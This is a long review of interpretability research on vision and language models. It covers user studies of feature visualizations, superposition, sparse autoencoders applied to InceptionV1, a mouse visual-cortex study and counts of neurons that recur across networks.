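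Some neurons also reflected prejudices that the model had learned from the internet. The team found a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. To check that the association between Muslims and terrorism wasn't limited to one neuron, the researchers compared the whole layer's responses to images of written words. Apart from words that contained "terror", the word most similar to "Terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

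Looking at neurons one by one doesn't reveal everything a model can recognize. OpenAI found that CLIP could often tell that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighborhood. The team couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, and the ability didn't seem to come from a simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay in a direction or some more complicated structure, which a browser for single neurons can't display. CLIP also had puzzling polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, perhaps because of their similar spelling. The team called such neurons "conjoined" but couldn't rule out that the similarity was a coincidence.

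### What the series left unfinished

Readers could check these descriptions themselves with OpenAI's *Microscope*, which let them look up a neuron in seconds instead of minutes. Generating a complete set of visualizations could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, which many outside researchers couldn't afford. In March 2021 OpenAI added every neuron in the version of CLIP that Goh's team had studied most closely. The site made it easy to dispute a label with a counterexample, but not to run the slower tests used on the curve detectors.

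In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause that it said might become indefinite. Its volunteer editors had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single article, and many were burnt out. They also no longer believed that a journal was the best way to encourage interactive articles. They thought that institutions that respected this kind of work would do so wherever it appeared, and that the main difficulty was the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills it required. Existing series could continue, and the editors encouraged other authors to publish on their own websites.

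The Circuits series stopped at nine articles, although its page still announces more. *Zoom In* had promised a detailed study of the circuit for left- and right-facing dog heads, including a test of the team's explanation by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles is about that circuit. The team also planned three articles on curve detectors, covering their behavior, their circuits and how they compare across models. Only the first two appeared in the series. For curve detectors, the neurons the team had studied most closely, the published evidence for universality therefore still consisted of the examples that *Zoom In* had called anecdotal.

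## 2020 to 2024: experiments on whether the images can be trusted

The Circuits team spent months testing ten curve detectors, but most visitors to Microscope had only a unit's images to judge it by. In 2020 a group at the University of Tübingen in Germany began to measure how much people learn from such images, first by testing whether the images help someone predict what a unit will respond to. Some of the same researchers later asked whether a network processes synthetic images the same way as photos. If it doesn't, an image can strongly activate a unit and still be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photos.

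### Guessing which photo activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, had people guess how channels of InceptionV1 would respond. Each participant saw two photos, one from among those that activate a channel most strongly and one from among those that activate it least. They also saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and nine that weakly activate it. Participants picked the photo they thought activated the channel more, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

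The reference images were either synthetic images made by the method from *Feature Visualization* or photos from ImageNet. The team had intended the photos as a simple baseline for the synthetic images to beat.

| Reference images | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, nine from each extreme | 82% | 72% |
| Photos, nine from each extreme | 92% | 91% |
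| One synthetic image with high activation | not tested | about 65% |
| One photo with high activation | not tested | 73% |
| None | close to 50% | not tested |

An accuracy of 82% is far above chance, so synthetic images contain information about what a unit responds to. But photos worked better, and they are easier to produce because they don't require choosing regularizers or running an optimization. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were also more confident with photos and took 3.7 seconds less on average.

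One objection is that the comparison favors photos, because participants had to make predictions about photos. Borowski and colleagues replied that these explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer for researchers who want to know how a classifier handles photos, but it matters less to those who want to know everything that can excite a unit.

The experiments also tested whether the choice of units or participants' expertise affected performance. Critics had suspected that researchers published only the most legible units. Participants did slightly better on units that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as interpretable than on random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People familiar with this kind of network did no better than others. With so few participants, neither result rules out a modest difference.

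Some participants found the synthetic images intuitive, while others found them exhausting to interpret. The researchers were often surprised that participants had picked the right photo and couldn't tell how they had done it.

The team also made the task as easy as it could. If the references show dogs and the options are a dog and a car, people will pick the dog whether they think the unit detects snouts, fur or whole heads. A high score therefore shows that people have a rough idea of what the unit responds to, but not that they could tell which of these labels is right.

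### Guessing the effect of a covered patch

*Feature Visualization* had made a more specific claim for synthetic images, that "optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". Olah relied on this claim when he used a synthetic image to argue that unit 4b:409 detects dog heads and not just snouts. If the claim is right, synthetic images should especially help people work out which part of a photo excites a unit.

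In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photo that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel patch covering about a sixth of the photo. In one copy they placed the patch where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For a snout detector, that would be the copy with the snout still visible.

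The analysis included 50 crowd workers for each of five displays. The paper's two first authors also did the task, as experts.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photos | 67% | 73% |
| Five photos and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photos blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, and its results section gives 67%.)

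Every kind of reference image helped a little, and synthetic images helped no more than the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The utility of synthetic images was 0.07 in this experiment. In the first 2020 experiment, it was about 0.3 for synthetic images and about 0.4 for photos. The images were much more useful for getting a rough idea of a unit than for working out which part of a photo it responds to.

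Even the small gain looks less impressive beside some rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gave the right answer 63% of the time, as did choosing the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. Participants seem to have partly relied on rules like these, since their choices agreed fairly well with those of a program that chose the copy with the less eye-catching area hidden. Synthetic images apparently left more room for interpretation than photos, since two people who had seen synthetic images had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.14, compared with 0.33 for two people who had seen photos, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

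The experiment shows only that synthetic images have no special advantage at revealing causes, not that they mislead people. The task was also hard because a square patch rarely covers exactly the feature that matters. Even its designers reached at most 73% accuracy. Accuracy varied a lot between units. It was high for one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and below chance for another. It also tended to be higher when the two patches' effects on the activation differed more. Some synthetic images may therefore show precisely what their units respond to, but a person browsing a website wouldn't know which ones.

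### Newer networks and less extreme photos

These results came from InceptionV1, which researchers had chosen partly because its units seemed easy to interpret. They had reason to hope that larger networks would be even easier. A network with more neurons has less need to store several features in the same neuron. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognize.

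*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this hope on nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. The researchers repeated the 2020 task with 84 randomly chosen units per network and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers. About 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks.

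None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photos as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, though slightly less often for the two most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for InceptionV1. Photos were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. One network had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which researchers expected to make its synthetic images clearer. These images were more helpful than those of the ordinary version, but photos still worked much better.

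The comparison between photos and synthetic images therefore applies to several networks. It is less clear how much of the synthetic images' disadvantage comes from the recipe used to make them, which researchers had developed mainly for InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they couldn't reconsider every setting.

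They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50. Earlier participants had compared photos from the extremes of a unit's activation. Now the photo with high activation came from the 99th percentile, so in a set of a million photos, 10,000 would activate the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply with photos as references and almost to chance with synthetic images.

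The team looked for but found no sign that units responded to one thing at the 99th percentile and to something else at the very top, which could have explained part of this drop. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. Units with high scores on the first version of the task also didn't reliably show small drops on the harder one.

This result is probably the most serious one for websites that show only the images that activate each unit most strongly. A label based on those images may accurately describe a few hundred photos but help little with the rest. The lists of top sentences for BERT had a similar weakness. The result also suggests that Cammarata was right to sort images from a curve detector's whole range of activations, even though that meant labeling hundreds by hand.

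Few researchers can afford to do that for every unit. The team estimated that running even its short guessing task on all of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000 in payments to crowd workers. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with people's accuracy. According to Brendel Group's interactive page about the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the ranking of networks from the 2023 experiment. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes related measures. A program converts a unit's example images into vectors that represent their meaning, then estimates how clear their common theme is and whether they have several distinct themes. The researchers compared these estimates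 with people's judgments in user studies.

An explorer could use such scores to warn visitors about units whose images are hard to read. But a high score would mean only that people can probably predict the unit's response in this kind of test, not that the unit's label is right or that the unit affects the network's answer. Zimmermann's team wants to use the scores to train more interpretable networks.

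### Better images

Synthetic images can look worse for newer networks than for InceptionV1. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) examined images that the 2017 method produced for a vision transformer. On average, these images contained far more high-frequency detail than photos do. The random shifts and rotations that had limited this detail in older networks no longer worked well enough.

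Their solution builds on the idea of treating an image as a sum of waves. Along one row of pixels, a wave has the form

r cos(kx + φ),

where k is its frequency, r is its magnitude and φ is its phase. The magnitude is the wave's strength, and the phase determines where its peaks fall. A sharp edge appears where many waves rise together, so the phases largely determine the shapes in the picture. Psychological experiments had found that people rely more on phase than on magnitude when they recognize objects.

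The 2017 method adjusted both the magnitudes (r) and the phases (φ). Fel's team fixed every magnitude at its average value in ImageNet photos and adjusted only the phases, so the image can't fill up with high-frequency patterns, however long the search runs. Their method needs only two random changes at each step, cropping the image and adding a little noise, while the team used ten for the older method.

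To compare the two methods, the researchers tested whether six other classifiers recognized the images. For example, they used a ResNet to make images for 500 classes, and VGG16, an older network, recognized the intended class in 90% of the new images and 20% of the old ones. This shows that the new images contain features that other networks associate with the same class, but not that they are more faithful to the original network. Even a faithful image of a feature that only the original network uses should be hard for other networks to recognize.

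The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Fel and colleagues adapted the covered-patch task and analyzed the answers of 174 participants. They had to change the task because people in a pilot version were right 83% of the time without seeing any reference images. In the pilot, the patch that did little harm had often covered only background, so in the main experiment it covered a different object or a different part of the same object.

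The new images helped people significantly more than the old images or no images did. The old images weren't significantly better than none. The paper expresses these effects in terms of odds. For someone with a 60% chance of being right without images, the estimated effect of the new images would raise that chance to about 79%. The published differences imply an increase to about 66% with the old images, which is close to the result of the 2021 experiment. The old images therefore probably had a small effect, which this experiment wasn't precise enough to distinguish from zero.

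This suggests that some of the disappointing results came from how the images were made, not from the use of synthetic images in general. But all the units in the experiment were in the output layer and stood for familiar classes such as peacocks and broccoli. Images of these classes may be easier to use than images for a hidden unit that has no name. The experiment also had no group that saw photos, so it can't show whether the new method would have closed the gap that Borowski's team found.

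When Fel's team removed the random crops and noise, the resulting images activated the class unit more than twice as strongly but looked less like photos by the team's measures. The team acknowledged that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well. A network may rely on something that a person would consider irrelevant, and revealing it may require an image with frequencies unlike those of photos. This might matter for high-low frequency detectors, which the team didn't test.

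The team used the new method for a website called Lens, which displays the main directions that a ResNet-50 uses for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The designers put synthetic images next to crops from real photos to make it harder for visitors to see only what they expect.

### Whether photos and synthetic images activate the same units

Experiments with people can show whether an image is useful, but not how the network responds to it. Geirhos and colleagues, including Zimmermann and Brendel, tested the network's response directly in InceptionV1. They reasoned that a good synthetic image for the "cat" unit should activate mostly the same units in earlier layers as a photo of a cat. If it activates different ones, it is poor evidence of how the network recognizes real cats.

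The team compared activations with Spearman's correlation, which uses only their order. For each input, the software ranks all the activations in a layer from highest to lowest. If there are no ties, the correlation between the rankings of two inputs is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of activations and d is the difference between an activation's two ranks. Suppose a layer has four activations, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 for one input and 2, 1, 3, 4 for another. The sum of the squared differences is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

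The raw number is hard to interpret, because even two photos of cats differ in many ways. The team therefore measured three similarities in every layer: between photos of the same class (s_same), between photos of different classes (s_diff), and between photos and synthetic images of the same class (s_syn). They then calculated

normalized similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A value of 1 means a synthetic image of a cat is as similar to a cat photo as another cat photo is. A value of 0 means it is no more similar than a photo of an airplane or a pizza. For example, if s_same is 0.6, s_diff is 0.4 and s_syn is 0.45, the result is 0.25.

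Comparing every pair of photos would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers chose ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. The normalized similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The researchers concluded that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

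A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would fail in the same way. The team repeated the baseline measurements with two other collections of photos, one with new photos of the ImageNet classes and one with only objects outside those classes. In both collections, photos of the same class were much more similar to one another than the synthetic images were to ImageNet photos, except in the last few layers. Being somewhat unfamiliar to the network is therefore not enough to explain the result, though the synthetic images may be much further from the training photos than either collection was.

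The result is strong evidence against treating a synthetic image of a cat as a typical cat image. The team's general conclusion goes further than the experiment, which covered only class units in the last layer. These were a good choice because everyone agrees on what a "cat" unit should detect, but the Circuits articles mostly concerned hidden units much earlier in the network. A synthetic image for a curve detector in layer 3b passes through only a few layers before it reaches the detector, so it has less opportunity to take an unusual path through the network. The experiment also doesn't bear directly on the drawings and weights that supported the claim about curves.

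The position of features within the images may also explain part of the result. The team compared whole layers, including the position of each activation. Photographers tend to put the object near the center, against a simpler background, whereas synthetic images often repeat the same pattern across the frame. An image could contain the right features in the wrong places and get a low score, especially in early layers. The two extra collections don't rule this out, because they also consist of photos. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would help settle the question.

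A method can also pass this check and still mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained only on photos of cows on grass, with a unit that responds to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of cows on grass would pass because it would activate much the same units as the photos, but someone looking at it would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. The strongly activating photos would pass for the same reason. A method meant to show how a network handles photos should at least pass this check, but that shouldn't be the only requirement.

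A model's owner can change the synthetic images without changing the model's ordinary behavior, as the paper showed with deliberately altered networks, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on these images.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues proved that better optimization can't guarantee a solution to these problems, because even a perfect search finds only the inputs that activate a unit most and least.

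Consider two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x and g(x) = x²⁰.

The functions f and g both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so a perfect search for the extremes would return the same answer for each. But at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is about 0.12. Someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell whether the value at 0.9 was close to the maximum or the minimum.

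For a real unit, x would be an image instead of a single number. The first function is like a unit that responds to anything roughly resembling its synthetic image, and the second is like one that responds only to near-perfect matches. The two units could have identical synthetic images. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure their responses to inputs between the extremes, as researchers did for the curve detectors with tuning curves.

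The proof uses a pair of functions that differ even more. Both equal 0 at x = 0.8 and 1 at x = 1, and both stay between 0 and 1. One stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises in a straight line. The other starts rising at x = 0.8, reaches 1 at x = 0.9 and stays there. At x = 0.9, the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

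The theorem generalizes this argument. For any fixed rule that predicts a unit's activations from its two extreme images and their activations, there is a possible unit with the same images and activations for which the rule is wrong on some input by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the middle of the range is never wrong by more than that, so the images can't guarantee better predictions than a guess made without looking at them. This holds for neural networks in general and even for functions that only ever increase, but not for a straight-line function of a single number, since two points determine a line.

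The theorem is compatible with the finding that people can predict a unit correctly 82% of the time, because it concerns the worst case, and participants saw units from a network that had learned from photos. Training may tend to produce units that behave as people would expect from their images. Geirhos and colleagues accept this possibility, but they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They don't know how often training produces them. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer photos, because the team notes that it can be extended to a unit's most strongly activating dataset examples. It is best read as a proof that the images need support from other evidence, and it doesn't estimate how often they mislead.

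The team also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they started from photos that already activated the unit and had software search for ways to increase the activation further. Units for which the search began in a steadier direction were somewhat easier for people to interpret (correlation 0.36). The straightness of the whole search path was almost unrelated to people's accuracy. The researchers called this evidence preliminary, and the two results don't yet give designers much guidance.

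### Using the images to explore

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form ideas about what a unit might do, but not to confirm those ideas. They also recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run their similarity check on it, and that researchers always combine synthetic images with other evidence, including dataset examples.

Feature visualization's developers had already given some of this advice. *Feature Visualization* warned that the technique would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and it used dataset examples to correct a first impression of unit 4a:143. Chris Olah and Ari Morcos gave feedback on the critical paper, which notes that the people it thanks don't necessarily share its opinions. The disagreement is mainly about the stronger claim that synthetic images isolate causes. Participants in the 2021 experiment did not benefit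 from that advantage, though they had a good opportunity to.

Showing photos next to synthetic images doesn't fully solve the problem either. In that experiment, people who saw both did no better than people who saw only one kind. But they spent only about eight seconds on each choice and had no reason to look for contradictions. The photos helped with 4a:143 because someone noticed that they didn't fit the first explanation. A researcher has time to do this, but someone who glances at a page with both kinds of image may not.

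For its best-supported claims, about curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, the Circuits team used synthetic images to suggest what the detectors might do, then tested those ideas with other methods. Most of the evidence for both claims would remain even if all the synthetic images turned out to be misleading. The 2026 studies of tissue scans and bird photos didn't use synthetic images as confirmation either.

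The argument about 4b:409 is more vulnerable, because Olah used the synthetic image to confirm a hypothesis and settle what the unit detects. People in the 2021 experiment faced the same kind of decision, and synthetic images helped them no more than photos did. The experiments don't show that Olah was wrong, and the image is still some evidence for his answer.

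## 2021 to 2026: which findings were reproduced

By 2021, most of the evidence for the Circuits claims came from the team that had made them and from one model, InceptionV1. Other researchers have since re-examined several of the claims using new methods, newer models and, in one case, live mice. Much of this work grew out of the problem of polysemantic neurons, which the original team couldn't solve.

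### Five features in two dimensions

The Circuits team had proposed superposition to explain neurons like 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. The hypothesis is hard to test in InceptionV1, because nobody has a complete list of the network's features to compare with its neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data instead, so they knew the features in advance.

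The simplest of these networks squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The main result, as Olah summarized it in a later talk, is that the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions when those features are present most of the time. As the features become rarer, it stores more, until five share a two-dimensional space.

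Rarity matters because features that are present together can interfere with each other. Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, its dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero correctly leaves only the first feature. But if the first and third features are both present with strength 1, their dot products fall to 0.19 and the second feature's rises to 0.62. The same two steps then remove both features that are present and leave the second, which is absent.

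These experiments show that training can produce superposition, and under what conditions. They don't show that superposition produced 4e:55, and Olah called the evidence from large models only suggestive. He also concluded that neurons with clear meanings may represent especially common or important features, while the network's other features are represented in mixtures. That would limit what people can learn by browsing neurons.

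Polysemantic neurons are easy to find in newer models. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced how each neuron in a vision transformer version of CLIP affects the output through later attention heads. They found that each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images and pointed in roughly one direction in the space where CLIP compares images with text. Words also have vectors in that space, so they could approximate each neuron's direction as a sum of text vectors. The descriptions for one neuron included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

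Gandelsman and colleagues then used these overlaps to predict CLIP's mistakes, much as the activation atlas team had done with a baseball and a whale. Their software generated images containing things that share neurons with the wrong class, and the paper reports that CLIP misclassified these images at a significant rate. This is better evidence than the word lists alone, because the predictions could have failed.

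### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

If a network's activations are sums of a few features from a much larger set, software might be able to recover that set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is present, and b is a constant vector. In the standard design, fᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the activations, with negative results replaced by zero. If every direction has length 1, training minimizes

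‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term penalizes errors. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most features to zero, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose an SAE has three directions available, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), to represent the activation vector (3, 4). The first two reproduce the vector with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, while the third reproduces it alone with a strength of 5. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty on total strength favors the single feature. If the two coordinates are neurons, the SAE has described their joint activity as one feature.

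Researchers had already used SAEs to find interpretable features in language models when Gorton applied them to InceptionV1 in 2024. She trained them on five early layers, ending with 3b, where the known curve detectors are. She sampled activations at ten positions in each training photo, favoring those with strong activations because most of an image tends to be background. Training used 5 billion activations. In 3b she analyzed only the branch where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated.

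She took precautions that had not been taken for many earlier labels. For each feature, she looked at photos from ten evenly spaced activation levels, citing the study of BERT's misleading top sentences. For curves, she also repeated the 2020 test with drawn arcs of different orientations and radii.

Some SAE features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. The original team had found these gaps in its tuning curves, so the result confirms the family of detectors and explains why it looked incomplete. The network represents the missing orientations as combinations of neurons, which a page about a single neuron wouldn't reveal.

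Gorton also examined 3b:359, a "double curve" neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. It split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. She suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with heavier L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also means the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses, and she can't tell from this experiment which setting gives the features closest to those the network uses.

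In other cases, the SAE helped explain neurons that had been hard to label. The Circuits team could not categorize neuron 44 in the network's second layer, but Gorton found that it contributed to features for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and more complex patterns. The SAE split neuron 3b:376, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

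Gorton called the paper a very early report and said she believed its examples were representative but wasn't trying to defend that belief systematically. The paper doesn't count how many neurons split cleanly. Its evidence comes from what activates the features, and it doesn't test whether later layers depend on them. The curve result is more secure than the rest because it includes a direct measurement of responses to drawn arcs. It is also a fairly independent check, since it used a different method and came from an author outside the original team, although Olah gave feedback.

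### A fault in a copy of InceptionV1

A footnote in Gorton's paper describes a discrepancy that matters to anyone repeating the Circuits experiments. The original InceptionV1 model ran on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Lucent, a widely used feature visualization library, provides a copy converted for PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow. Gorton compared the two and found that the conversion had slightly changed local response normalization, which rescales each activation according to how active nearby channels are.

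Gorton reported that this seemingly minor change significantly altered the model's behavior. Normalization happens early in InceptionV1, so any error there affects the input to every later layer. She corrected her own copy and submitted the fix to the library.

A replication that used the uncorrected copy tested a slightly different network with the same weights. If it found curve detectors, the result still supports the general claim, perhaps slightly more strongly because the detectors survived the change. A failure to find something could be due to the software. Exact comparisons are affected most, because the curve detectors were so sensitive to small changes that two versions of the network are unlikely to agree on individual numbers. Researchers who relied on the copy would need to rerun those measurements on the corrected model. OpenAI had joked about the five versions of InceptionV1,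 but the differences between versions turned out to be a real problem, and linking to a neuron's page doesn't solve it if the experimenter's software loads a different model.

### Fine detail beside a blur in the mouse brain

Evidence related to high-low frequency detectors came from neuroscience. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, asked how much an image can change while a neuron keeps responding strongly to it. They studied the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing in the brain.

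Feature visualization needs gradients, which nobody can calculate through a living brain. The team got around this with an experiment that took two days:

1. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photos while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. On photos kept out of training, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.71, after a correction for noise.
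3. They used this model to synthesize the most exciting image for each neuron. They then made 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible, while the model still predicted at least 85% of the response to the best image.
4. On the next day, they showed the images to the same neurons.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced an average of 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the model's prediction of 85%. As a control, the team altered the best image in random directions, keeping these versions closer to it than any of the varied images were. These altered versions produced only 55% as much response as the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerated particular changes to the best image, rather than responding to anything that resembled it.

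In the varied images for many neurons, one part of the neuron's field of view always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from a fixed part and random pieces of texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the varied images, compared with 31% for images made entirely of texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the textured part contained finer detail than the fixed part.

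The team also used the model to test whether the neurons might help detect boundaries. They took outlines of birds from labeled photos and filled the bird and the background with stripes of different widths and orientations. For 99% of the modeled neurons, the image that excited the neuron most contained a boundary. The preferred boundaries depended more on differences in stripe width than on differences in orientation.

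Ding's team notes that this closely resembles high-low frequency detectors, which also contrast fine detail with coarse patterns and help to detect boundaries. It is a parallel, not a replication, because the mouse study tested a different claim. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not describe one side tolerating shifts while the other stays fixed, and Ding's team did not look in mice for the two groups of earlier units that feed the detectors. The experiment with striped birds took place entirely in the model. A replication would measure the family of detectors in additional artificial networks, with the original patterns and an analysis of the weights. Still, the parallel makes it less likely that the detectors are a quirk of a few networks trained on similar photos.

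The study also tests image synthesis. The neurons were outside the model that produced the images, so the images could easily have failed. The team synthesized several different images, an idea that *Feature Visualization* had used in 2017, and this revealed a structure that a single best image would have hidden.

Photos would have been a poor substitute for the synthetic images. The team used the model to search more than 41 million pieces of photos, and it predicted that only 0.006% would excite a neuron as strongly as its varied synthetic images. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such pieces. These pieces looked much like the synthetic images but were less diverse. This result favors synthetic images, whereas in other experiments people learned more from photos than from synthetic images of InceptionV1's units.

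It doesn't overturn those experiments, because an image can excite a neuron without helping a person understand it, and the team had selected neurons with unusually varied images for the main test. Further experiments, such as covering each part in turn, make the team's description of the two parts convincing. The best image produced only 33% of its usual response without the textured part, and 74% without the fixed part.

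### How many neurons recur in other networks

The Circuits team had supported universality, its boldest claim, only with examples from a few networks. Later researchers looked for matches automatically, by running the same inputs through two networks and comparing every pair of neurons. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

r = E[(a − μₐ)(b − μ_b)] / (σₐσ_b),

where a and b are the two neurons' activations, μ is a neuron's average and σ its standard deviation. Two neurons that rise and fall together have a correlation near 1, even if one produces much larger numbers.

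*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight vision models, including transformers and networks that generate images. It kept a pair of neurons from different models only if each was among the other's five closest matches. It typically found about 50 shared concepts, including outlines, shading, heads and hands. This extends the claim of shared features well beyond the convolutional classifiers the Circuits team examined, but the paper's main result, a dictionary of shared concepts, doesn't show how much of each network is shared.

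In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) counted the neurons that recurred across five copies of the same language model. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, which should make matches easier to find. Because some pairs among nearly 100,000 neurons will correlate by chance, the team repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted that result. They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation, averaged over the other copies, was above 0.5. The share of universal neurons was 1.2% in GPT2-medium, 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small.

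The few that passed usually had clear meanings. For example, some responded to a particular letter, and one responded when the previous token contained a comma. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that no principled threshold exists, so the percentages depend on the one they chose.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a looser rule. Two neurons match if each is the other's closest counterpart, however weak the correlation. These are their counts for pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random seed:

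| Model size (parameters) | Neurons | Matched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 17% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 13% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5% |

Pythia-160M has a matched share of 9% here and 1.3% under Gurnee's rule, so the percentage depends heavily on how a match is defined. The trend is more informative. The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68, so doubling the neurons gives about 60% more matches and reduces the matched share by about a fifth. Dravid and colleagues found similar trends between different families of language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

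Superposition may explain this. In Dravid et al.'s model, a network divides a limited capacity among features whose importance falls with their rank r as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Making a feature cleaner in a single neuron helps, but with diminishing returns. The best allocation gives each of the most important features a neuron almost to itself and leaves the others mixed. The number of clean features then grows only as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons, so an exponent of 0.68 corresponds to a β of about 1.5. Clean neurons should match between networks because a single shared feature dominates each one, while each network mixes the remaining features differently.

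The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow. To test this in vision models, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether each neuron's top 20 images shared a single theme. The share of neurons with a single theme rose with network size among matched neurons and fell among the others. This agrees with the prediction, but top images are the kind of evidence that misled people about BERT, and the researchers treat the measure as a proxy.

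The team put one neuron through a tougher test. It came from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and seemed to respond to JavaScript. The team used its activations to pick out JavaScript functions from a separate collection of code in several languages. The neuron had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, while an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09. The label "song meanings" for BERT's neuron 221 failed this kind of check, which uses a new dataset with known answers. The JavaScript neuron is a single, deliberately chosen case, but it shows that some neuron labels hold on new data.

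Models also seem to depend on matched neurons. Dravid's team found that removing them sharply reduced performance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that the share of universal neurons grew from under 5% to nearly 6% during training, and that removing them affected the model's predictions. It also reports that removing all the other neurons changed little. That result is surprising, since the others make up about 94% of the total, and it needs confirmation before anyone builds on it.

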